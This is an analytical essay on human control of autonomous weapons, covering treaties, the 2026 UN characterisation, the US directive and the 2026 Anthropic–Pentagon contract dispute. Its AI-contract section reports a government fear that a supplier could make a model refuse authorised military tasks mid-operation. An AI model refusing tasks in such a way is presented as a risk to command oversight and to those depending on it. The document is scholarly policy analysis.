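| Javelin | The object the gunner locked on to | Wherever that object moves during the flight | Seconds | None after launch |
| Brimstone, area search | Anything that resembles an armoured vehicle on radar | A box that the crew sets | Roughly a minute or less | None after launch |
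| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Ships that its sensors detect | Up to thousands of square kilometres of sea | Half an hour or more | None after launch |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Fast objects heading for the ship | A few kilometres around the ship | As long as the mode is on | A hold-fire order, within seconds |

The chance to abort an attack, which many definitions of control emphasise, is a poor guide to which of these weapons people find acceptable. Few people would say that a Javelin gunner lacks control, even though the gunner cannot abort the attack after launch. A Phalanx crew can abort but will often be too slow to do so.

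Multiplying area by duration doesn't reliably measure how much the user has left open, either. A mine that covers one square metre for twenty years scores about 0.18 square kilometre-hours. The loitering munition in the invented strike, which searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, scores 200, over a thousand times as much. Yet the mine may well be worse, because it remains on a road after the armies have left and farmers have returned. The important factor is how likely something other than the intended target is to come within the weapon's reach and set it off. That likelihood depends on the place and the target profile as well as on area and duration.

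Each weapon in the table also has strict limits that offset its looser ones. The mine has an unlimited lifetime but cannot move. Brimstone moves, but only for a short time. The Phalanx may stay on for hours, but it covers a small area, usually at sea, and fires at objects that behave as few civilian craft do. A precedent for each of these freedoms separately therefore does not justify combining them all in one weapon. No weapon in service is a precedent for a munition with the mine's lifetime, the anti-ship missile's search area and Brimstone's lack of a recall command, which would search for targets across a province for years with nobody able to stop it.

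### Whether long use shows enough control

The international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts doubt that old weapons should serve as a benchmark. For *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they catalogued automated and autonomous functions in 28 air-defence systems from around the world and studied accidents, including those in which Patriot and Aegis crews shot down friendly or civilian aircraft.

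Bode and Watts found that automation had gradually changed the operator's job from controlling the weapon to supervising it. They hold that operators can control a specific targeting decision only if they understand how the system reaches its results and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation outside, and can question the system's output. Complexity and speed make each of these harder. An operator with only seconds to act and no other source of information can do little more than trust the system.

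Bode and Watts argue more broadly that practice has lowered what counts as control before diplomats have agreed on any definition. Engineers automated one function after another, armed forces trained people to work with the results, and states came to treat the arrangement as normal, without anyone deciding in a public debate that this minimal human role was enough.

The evidence that the operator's role has changed is stronger than the evidence that the standard has changed. A catalogue can show which functions a system automates, but it shows less about how crews use them day to day. Accidents can show how supervision fails but not how often, because a study of accidents leaves out the occasions when an operator caught the machine's error. Air defence is also an extreme case, since the speed of the threat leaves less time for human judgement than in most other missions. Governments may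 tolerate limited supervision there as an emergency measure without accepting it elsewhere.

Still, Horowitz and Scharre provide a fairly clear example of the process that Bode and Watts describe. They derived their three components of meaningful human control from "an examination of how weapons are used today". If today's use already involves too little control, this method will build that deficiency into the standard. The reasoning works only if we have some grounds other than past use for thinking that the old weapons are acceptable. For the Phalanx, which navies have used since 1980, those grounds are its short range and distinctive targets.

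### Exempt them, grade them or give some up

The simplest way to resolve the dilemma is to exempt existing weapons. A treaty could list them, set a cut-off date or define autonomous weapons to exclude them. The American directive on autonomous weapons, for example, does not apply to mines. An exemption would make agreement much easier, because governments rarely give up equipment they rely on.

But a weapon's age has little to do with how well people control it. If an old missile may search an area for tanks, a new one that does the same is not objectionable merely because it is newer. A manufacturer might also change a gun's software so that it fires at many more kinds of object, but keep the gun's name. A government would then have to decide whether the gun was still exempt, and if it was, the exemption would protect the changes that most need attention.

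A definition can also exempt existing weapons by covering only machines that have not yet been built. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) illustrate this problem with British policy. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. No machine of the time came close to meeting that definition, so Britain could make this promise without giving up any weapon, including the Brimstone missiles its aircraft already carried. Lundgren and Wood propose that a definition should be "time-neutral", meaning that it should not be designed to ensure that the things it describes do or do not yet exist.

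Another answer is to let the required control vary with context. The Phalanx can then meet the standard because it defends a ship against missiles in a small area, usually far from civilians, even though the same degree of automation would be unacceptable in a gun covering a street. Amoroso and Tamburrini's graduated rules take this approach and set a lower requirement for systems that defend occupied sites and vehicles. On this view, the choice is not only between a strict standard and a loose one, so the dilemma is much weaker.

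A graded standard can be abused by adding relevant circumstances until every weapon that one's own side possesses counts as having just enough control. One can guard against this by checking whether any weapon in service fails the standard. Some do if the standard gives serious weight to area, duration and the risk to bystanders. A pressure-fuzed mine with no timer fails on a road that civilians will use again, and the Tomahawk anti-ship missile fails in a busy shipping lane, though perhaps not in an empty ocean.

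So defenders who take this route also have to accept that some old weapons fail the standard, at least in some uses. That is not absurd, because states have rejected weapons already in service before. Most armies regarded anti-personnel mines as ordinary equipment until a majority of states banned them in a 1997 treaty, and the fact that armies already held them would have been a weak objection to the ban. Such decisions can be reversed, and several European states have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Armed forces have also tightened control without a treaty. When Britain wanted to use Brimstone in Afghanistan, where civilians and fighters were often close together, it added a laser seeker so that the crew could mark the particular target.

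The drawback is political, because the need for consensus gives diplomats a reason to prefer exemptions or vague wording. That does not show that the standard is incoherent, since a rule can be consistent even if some governments dislike it.

### Rules with numbers in them

Two treaties already regulate devices of this kind in detail, and those who call the whole subject too vague for law have to explain how that was possible.

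The CCW's protocol on mines, amended in 1996, limits how long certain anti-personnel mines may remain dangerous. It relies on self-destruction, in which the mine blows itself up after a set time, and self-deactivation, in which an essential component, such as a battery, runs down irreversibly and the mine stops working. Manufacturers must design the mines so that no more than 10 per cent fail to destroy themselves within 30 days and, with both mechanisms combined, no more than one in a thousand still functions after 120 days.

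Under these limits, up to 1,000 mines in a field of 10,000 may remain after a month, and up to ten may still work after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently and the first fails in 10 per cent of cases, the second may fail in at most 1 per cent, since 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. Engineers can design mines to meet these limits, and inspectors can test samples against them.

The limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and to those that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. The rules for anti-vehicle mines are much weaker. Scattered anti-vehicle mines must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol gives no number of days. Hand-laid ones need neither. The parties later tried to negotiate stricter rules for anti-vehicle mines but failed to agree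 on them at their 2006 review conference. They could not agree to give up military advantages. Language was not the obstacle, because the same diplomats had already found words and numbers for anti-personnel mines.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, which more than a hundred states have joined, is even more instructive. It bans munitions that scatter small explosive submunitions over an area, but it excludes certain sensor-fuzed weapons. One example is the German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions above a group of vehicles. Each one sinks towards the ground on a parachute, scans an area below it with infrared and radar sensors, and fires at a vehicle if it detects one. To qualify for the exclusion, a munition must meet all five of these criteria:

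- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each submunition can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The German shell passes, but the American CBU-105 bomb, which works on a similar principle, fails. It releases ten canisters that each throw out four sensor-fuzed warheads, so the total is not below ten whether one counts canisters or warheads. A reader with the technical data can check this in a minute without deciding what "meaningful" means.

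However, none of the five criteria mentions a person. The negotiators wanted to prevent indiscriminate effects over a wide area and unexploded remnants, so they required each submunition to detect a single target, treating automatic target detection as a safeguard. The treaty supports the view that precise rules for autonomous devices are possible, but it does not show that anyone can write a precise rule for human control. It may suggest an alternative: directly limit what a weapon can reach and how long it lasts, rather than regulate the operator's state of mind.

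Limits of that kind would resolve many of the engineer's questions about the loitering munition. But they would not address the moral argument for human control, and they become outdated. A limit of fewer than ten submunitions, for example, does not restrict a swarm of a hundred separate drones.

### What the 2026 characterisation covers

The Group of Governmental Experts took a broader approach in September 2026, when it adopted by consensus a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems in paragraph 25 of its final report. As Lundgren and Wood report the wording, it covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by their operator, and do so "in a way that results in loss of life".

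Like an earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the final version does not exclude a system from the characterisation merely because a human operator set the parameters of its targets. It does exclude a system if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target, or a "specific group of targets".

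Shortly before adoption, the chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the Group understood these phrases. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that "is capable of" governs everything after it. It does not matter what a system was designed for or what its primary function is. The Group had considered proposals to make these factors count but did not adopt them. A "specific group of targets" is a group that the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they have set only a category, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system is covered.

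The Phalanx is therefore covered, at least in automatic mode, because its crew sets only a category of fast, approaching objects. Its purpose of stopping missiles is irrelevant. It also counts as lethal, because under the characterisation a lethal system need only be capable of killing people, and the Phalanx's shells can do so. Lundgren and Wood think the wording is far too broad for this reason, since even a weapon that attacks only equipment can cause deaths when debris falls on an inhabited area.

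States had long argued over this point. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin by a disarmament group that follows the talks, records an early version that explained "lethal" as the capacity to cause death to a person. The chair later replaced this explanation with a shorter clause. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that in the final session South Korea wanted to write lethal force into the opening sentence, while New Zealand warned that this could make the characterisation too narrow. The text does mention loss of life, but a weapon only has to be capable of causing it, so the wording excludes few weapons that carry explosives or fire shells.

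The Javelin missile falls outside the debate because its gunner chooses the specific target before launch and the seeker only follows it. This exclusion is the easiest to defend, and it also covers a large class of ordinary guided weapons.

Brimstone is harder to classify. If a crew finds a column of twelve tanks and fires four missiles at it, leaving each seeker to pick one tank, the exclusion seems to apply because the column is a particular formation that people have identified. If the crew instead sends the same missiles to search a valley for any armoured vehicles, it has determined only a category of target, so the missiles are covered, even though their seekers do much the same work in both attacks.

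Bangladesh had a related concern, that "a specific group of targets" might allow a system to identify individual targets within a broader category. It preferred "a group of specific targets", which the ICRC had suggested and Panama and Colombia also favoured. The chair kept his own wording and addressed the concern in the recorded understanding. His explanation rules out the valley but still lets the missile choose an individual tank in the column, which Bangladesh's wording, read strictly, would not allow.

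A deeper problem is that capability is a property of the missile, while the exclusion concerns a particular attack. If the test is capability, Brimstone is an autonomous weapon even when its crew has identified the column, since it could have searched the valley. If the exclusion applies attack by attack, the same missile can be an autonomous weapon in one attack and not in the next. The chair's instruction to read the parts together does not settle this. The attack-by-attack reading makes good sense for rules on use, but anyone testing a weapon or reviewing it before purchase has to look at everything it can do, which favours the capability reading.

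The Tomahawk anti-ship missile shows why some states distrusted the exclusion altogether. The crew chose a specific ship, so the missile would appear to be excluded. But by the time it arrived, that ship might have sailed away and another taken its place. Ireland called this kind of gap a "loophole", because the operator's assessment of the target becomes less reliable during the search. Brazil proposed to close it by adding a reference to the moment and circumstances of the engagement, and Germany, Panama, Nigeria and New Zealand expressed varying degrees of sympathy for the idea.

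Another delegation objected, according to a United Nations transcript, that the essential question is who determines the target, and that a human has already made the critical judgement once personnel have determined a specific one. This is true of the Javelin, whose seeker stays locked on the object the gunner saw, but not of the anti-ship missile, which may strike a different ship from the one the human judged. A person's decision about a target controls the attack only if something connects that decision to the object the weapon hits. The chair's recorded explanation of what a specific group is covers who determined the targets, but not how long ago they did so.

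Whether mines are covered depends on the word "identify". Lundgren and Wood count landmines among the weapons that fit the standard definition of an autonomous weapon, and they think the Group's wording is largely modelled on that definition. On this reading, a pressure plate identifies its target by weight, and the person who lays the mine sets only a category of target, anything heavy enough. On a narrower reading, identifying an object means distinguishing it from other kinds of object, which a plate that reacts the same way to a tank and a bus does not do. Perversely, the characterisation would then exclude the crudest mines but cover those with sensors good enough to recognise tanks.

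Lundgren and Wood also object to definitions based on what a system "can" do, because a broken weapon cannot do it and might fall outside the rules. The same objection applies to the phrase "is capable of". They would add "if properly functioning", which would keep a faulty Phalanx within the definition and would easily fix the Group's text as well.

However, the characterisation only determines which weapons the rest of the report covers. It does not ban them, and the demands on their users come in later paragraphs. This makes a broad scope easier to accept, and states with automatic defences have taken care to protect those systems from the later demands. Turkey, for instance, put on record its understanding that the paragraph on human control does not preclude autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. A Phalanx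 that its crew has switched to automatic mode fits that description well.

The ICRC wanted stricter limits. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), circulated in August, the ICRC asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It also asked them to prohibit systems triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase from the definition of an anti-personnel mine. Earlier versions of the negotiating text had included the restriction on targets, but the draft report dropped it.

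These two sentences would give fairly clear answers for the older weapons. The Phalanx could still shoot at missiles and Brimstone could still search for tanks, subject to the other rules. If mines count as autonomous weapons, an anti-vehicle mine with a pressure plate could not comply anywhere civilian vehicles might reach it, because the plate cannot be set to respond only to military vehicles.

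## The American rule of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the 2026 AI contracts

The United States has applied its own undefined standard to weapons since November 2012. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The department's January 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept that requirement. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023), an official called the new text "a clarification, not a major change".

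A directive is an internal order, not a law. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that this one does not apply to law enforcement, border control or the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones abroad. Within the department, though, it covers everyone who designs, tests, buys or uses such weapons, so its long record is a test of whether people can work with an undefined standard.

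### Why "appropriate" has no definition

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed an opportunity to explain the phrase, and the Arms Control Association also noticed the omission. The American government left the phrase unexplained deliberately. It said in 2018 that it wanted a flexible word, because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. For example, a person should decide when to switch the Phalanx gun to automatic mode, but having a person approve each correction of its aim would only hinder it.

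American officials reject the word "control" for similar reasons. In a submission for the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report, quoted in Masoud Zamani's Lieber Institute essay, the government argued that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties. It added that no single level of human judgment suits every context, and that computers might perform some functions better than people.

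The point about context is a good objection to a fixed rule but not to "control" itself, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's graduated rules show. The point about computers, if true, is an equally strong objection to "judgment", because a function that a computer performs better needs less human control and less human judgment.

The Americans have a better case when they claim that "control" obscures the issue. The word suggests manual operation, whereas "judgment", on the official explanation, requires only human decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person can exercise one without the other. A Javelin gunner judges the target carefully but cannot control the missile after launch, while someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on physically controls the weapon but judges nothing. Distinction and proportionality are also judgments, so the American word is closer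 to what the law demands.

Judgment alone is not enough, however, because a commander may think hard about an attack and then launch a weapon that does something else. The directive therefore also requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If they can't, they must stop or get further input from the operator. The department must also be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Most people would call these requirements of control, though the directive avoids that word.

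"Appropriate" is weaker than "meaningful" in one respect. Meaningful control excludes an operator who merely obeys a screen, whereas an appropriate level of judgment could be very low or, for some functions, none. The directive also requires only that the design allow people to exercise judgment. A defender could reply that the law of war sets the minimum and that the directive obliges users to follow it. But then the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" adds nothing to that minimum, which is where a limit matters most.

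The American directive also does not require anyone to consider the particular tank in the invented drone strike, which puts it closer to Horowitz and Scharre's definition than to Sharkey's. People can make all the decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon before launch.

### The definitions and duties around the phrase

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system is close to the usual one, and it expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that a person steers by laser or wire, unarmed vehicles, or cyber capabilities.

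Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive all these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

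Four kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews, though not from the rest of the directive:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking equipment in sudden or massed attacks
- supervised systems that attack equipment to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

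The Phalanx comes under the second exemption. Unlike a cut-off date, this exemption treats a new gun the same as an old one if both have the same task. It covers only defence, so a swarm of attack drones could not qualify.

Every covered weapon's hardware and software must be tested in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. The display must clearly show the system's state, and the procedures for switching functions on and off must be clear. The services must certify that their operators are trained to exercise appropriate levels of judgment, and lawyers must review the weapon.

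Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limit. Much of the added text covers procedure, namely a flow chart that officials use to decide whether a weapon needs senior review and a working group that advises them.

### The tank-hunting munition under review

Suppose the department wants to develop the loitering munition from the invented strike, with its two-hour search for one model of tank.

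| Question | Answer for the munition | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the directive apply? | Yes, because it is a guided munition that selects targets | List of exclusions |
| Is it semi-autonomous? | No, because the operator chose a model of tank and not particular tanks | Glossary |
| Is it exempt as a defensive or non-lethal system? | No, because it hunts tanks and destroys them | List of exemptions |
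| Does it stay within the time and area its users intend? | Yes, if tests confirm the two limits | Testing |
| Does the design account for risks to anything that is not a target? | Doubtful, because nothing checks what is beside the tank | Reviewers' judgement |
| Does the display give clear feedback on the system's state? | Possibly, even without pictures | Inspection and reviewers' judgement |
| Does it allow appropriate levels of human judgment? | Open | Reviewers' judgement |

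The glossary has the most precise wording. It says that a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. An engineer can apply this distinction without any theory of human judgment, and under it this munition requires senior review.

A manufacturer might try to avoid the review. The directive also classes "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only targets an operator has selected. That classification would be plausible if crews promised to launch the munition only at a formation they had just located, and it searched for three minutes. It would not be plausible for a two-hour search, since other tanks could easily arrive. The directive sets no exact limit between the two. It does forbid commanders to use an exempt weapon later in a way that would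 have required review, unless they get specific approval.

Reviewers might have saved the bus by asking about risks to non-targets. They could insist that the munition check for other vehicles near the tank, or allow its use only where civilians cannot go. But they could also accept a promise that crews will study recent pictures. The directive sets no minimum distance between a tank and a bus and no maximum age for a picture.

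The department also could not dismiss the case of the bus because nothing had malfunctioned. The directive counts any inability to perform as intended as a failure, and lists unanticipated situations on the battlefield among the possible causes. But under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, and "acceptable" is another open term where an engineer would want a number.

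If the directive omitted the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the munition would still need two senior reviews, realistic tests, limits on time and area, an understandable display, trained operators and a legal opinion. But the reviewers would lose a general ground for refusing a weapon that passes every specific check, for instance because its display hurries operators into launching before they have thought. That ground may matter in an unusual case, though in ordinary cases an engineer gets nearly all the guidance from the definitions and procedures. Replacing the phrase with "meaningful human control" would probably leave the reviews much the same.

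The vagueness charge therefore needs some correction, because an institution can work with a vague standard if it decides who must apply it, when, and on what evidence. These procedures don't remove the vagueness, since three officials must still decide whether 100 square kilometres is too large an area. The directive assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets no thresholds itself. A treaty that adopted a vague phrase without such reviews would give designers much less guidance than the Pentagon's reviews do.

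### What is known about the reviews

There is little public evidence on whether the procedures restrain anyone. The department does not publish a list of the weapons it has reviewed, the reasons for its decisions or the number it has refused. The defence act for 2025 requires a yearly report to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and the act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of waivers. Members of the responsible committees may therefore know how the reviews have gone. Even a complete record with no refusals would be hard to interpret, because designers may avoid proposing weapons that they expect officials to reject.

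The nearest evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools for surveillance and tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets of responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches these guidelines was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the GAO expected no improvement.

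The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the GAO was not examining reviews under Directive 3000.09. But the findings are relevant to the directive because its reviewers must verify that a weapon with AI is consistent with the department's ethical principles and responsible AI strategy. They will have a poor basis for that check if the people who build the systems have not aligned their requirements with the tenets and have hardly anyone to advise them.

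### A policy under revision

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline fell in early September, but by December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text still appeared to be in force. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

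The memorandum doesn't mention the phrase about human judgment. The update must take account of rapid changes in AI and ensure that the forces adopt systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum also requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. This is a weaker standard than most campaigners have in mind, since someone who notices a bad strike and corrects the software before the next one arguably meets it.

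Other policies have already changed. The department revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without making it public, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI does so "with human monitoring", and it says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may be true in practice, but Directive 3000.09 contains no such rule, and its senior reviews exist so that officials can approve weapons that select their own targets.

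A memo can also change procedures. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reported that lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, services may not repeat a safety review unless something material has changed, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay. Many of these weapons defend bases and ships and would be exempt from senior review anyway, and a quick review can still be careful. But if the guidance in the American system comes from its procedures, a secretary who shortens them can weaken the standard without changing its wording.

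### Anthropic, OpenAI and the courts

The contract disputes of 2026 brought the same problem to companies that sell AI to the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a $200 million Pentagon contract. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and in September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

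Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This argument is narrower than the moral objection to letting machines kill, and it would no longer hold if the models became reliable. The scope of Anthropic's restriction is also unclear. News reports describe it as covering either lethal autonomous warfare or fully autonomous weapons, and under either description it is uncertain whether a munition with an abort command would count.

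The negotiations failed. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different statutes, which kept defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. By then OpenAI had reached its own agreement, which reportedly bars the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

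Anthropic sued in two courts because the designations rested on different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

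Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary. According to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report in myMotherLode, the majority had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly and honestly enforces restrictions does not pose the kind of risk the statute describes.

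Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. The rulings so far concern procurement law, free speech and due process, and neither court has decided how much human control a weapon needs.

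### When the customer writes the standard

OpenAI's clause relies partly on policy that the department writes itself, although law still limits the department from outside. A builder can safely promise a private client to follow the city's fire code, because neither of them writes it. The same promise to the city is weaker, because the city can relax the code and then demand a cheaper staircase.

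If the clause refers to policy as it stands when the department uses the model, any relaxation of Directive 3000.09 would also relax OpenAI's contract without the company's consent. OpenAI might not know its contract had changed, because some policy, such as the April targeting doctrine, is not public. The contract could also tighten if a later secretary wrote a stricter directive.

OpenAI has responded to this worry by maintaining that its contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed. The quoted words contain no date, so the rest of the agreement would have to establish this. If it does, relaxing the policies later would not loosen the contract. But the 2023 directive does not require "human control" of autonomous weapons. It requires appropriate levels of human judgment, which the American government has insisted for years is different from control. On a strict reading, then,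 the clause prohibits only what some other policy or law prohibits, and the government denies that existing law contains a general requirement of human control.

A court might read the clause more generously, reasoning that the parties must have meant it to have some effect. "Human control" could then mean whatever human role the directive requires, including the reviews. On that reading, the clause would prohibit the department from letting the model direct a weapon that had not undergone a required review. It would still permit the tank-hunting munition once three officials approved it or the deputy secretary waived their approval.

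Anthropic's restriction, by contrast, applies to a specific use regardless of the department's policy. That makes it firmer, and it is also why the government would not accept it. The June memorandum orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which the forces depend or prevent its use. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring read this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A supplier can still offer a clause like OpenAI's, which leaves the decision with the department, but a supplier that insists on its own limit now risks losing the business.

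### The case for leaving the decision to the state

The government has a serious argument against letting suppliers set their own limits. According to the White House memorandum, public trust in the armed forces rests on an unbroken chain of command that runs from elections through civilian leaders to the troops. An AI company's executives are outside that chain. Voters cannot remove them, and they may not know the classified facts that bear on an operation. If each supplier set its own limits, a headquarters using models from three suppliers might have to follow three policies, and one of the models might refuse a task during a battle.

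This argument is most persuasive about limits the company builds into the model, since the model can refuse unexpectedly when lives depend on it. It is less persuasive about a limit both sides have discussed openly for months. A commander who knows in advance that a model will not direct weapons can plan to use another, and a department that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere without designating it a risk.

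The argument also favours the state over the company, but it doesn't favour the department over the rest of the state. Congress is part of the democratic process that the memorandum invokes, and it could require human judgment by statute. If a contract took its standard from that statute, neither party could change the standard alone. The defence act for 2024 instead requires the secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain why, but leaves the content of the directive to the department.

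## Proportionality in attack as a precedent for an undefined standard

Defenders of meaningful human control often answer the charge of vagueness by pointing out that the law has many undefined terms. Courts decide every day whether drivers took "reasonable" care, for example. The closest precedent in the law of war is the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, which forbids attacks expected to cause "excessive" civilian harm without giving a numerical threshold. If soldiers and courts have made "excessive" reasonably definite through use, perhaps they could do the same for "meaningful".

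### Open texture and the cost of precision

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of undefined terms in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a lorry, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle or roller skates. Hart called this feature of legal language open texture. He thought it unavoidable, because legislators have to use general words and cannot foresee every case. Somebody, usually a judge, must decide the unclear cases in light of the rule's purpose.

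This only partly helps defenders of meaningful human control. "Vehicle" has a large core of settled cases and is doubtful at the edges, whereas "meaningful human control" has settled cases at both extremes, and the doubtful cases between them include weapons that armies use every day. Hart also assumed that somebody has the authority to settle doubtful cases.

Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of two ways of writing law. He defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content an adjudicator sets afterwards, when applying it. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The distinction is about timing rather than detail, since a rule could be very detailed, with a different limit for every type of road.

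Rules usually take more effort to write than standards, but standards take more effort to apply, because each person bound by one, and each judge, has to work out what it requires. Suppose a rule takes 100 hours to write and one hour to apply each time, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and four to apply. After 30 applications, each has taken 130 hours, and from then on the rule takes less time overall. Rules therefore suit frequent, similar conduct, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

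Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule whose requirements they can easily find out than a standard whose content is settled only after they act. This matters for weapons because a judgment issued ten years after an engineer finishes a munition cannot affect its design, though it may affect the design of the next one.

Armies use autonomous weapons in widely varying surroundings, which favours a standard for the decision to launch. But design questions, such as how reliable the abort link must be, come up once for each model, and the answer then applies to thousands of launches. Kaplow's reasoning suggests settling those questions beforehand.

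### "Excessive" before the Yugoslavia tribunal

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations set up in 1993, had several opportunities to define "excessive". One came after NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which killed about 500 civilians in 10,484 strike sorties. The tribunal's prosecutor asked a committee whether she should open an investigation, and it answered in 2000 in its *Final Report to the Prosecutor*.

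The committee had no trouble with extreme cases. An army may not bomb a refugee camp because people in it are knitting socks for soldiers, and it may bomb an ammunition dump even though a farmer is ploughing nearby. For cases in between, the committee listed four questions that remained unresolved, 23 years after states had adopted the Protocol:

- how much weight to give military advantage and how much to give civilian harm
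- what to include on each side of the comparison
- over what time and area to measure
- how much danger commanders must accept for their own forces in order to spare civilians

The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would weigh civilian harm against military advantage in the same way, or that commanders from different armies would always agree in close cases. It proposed relying on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander", and expected that in many cases such commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

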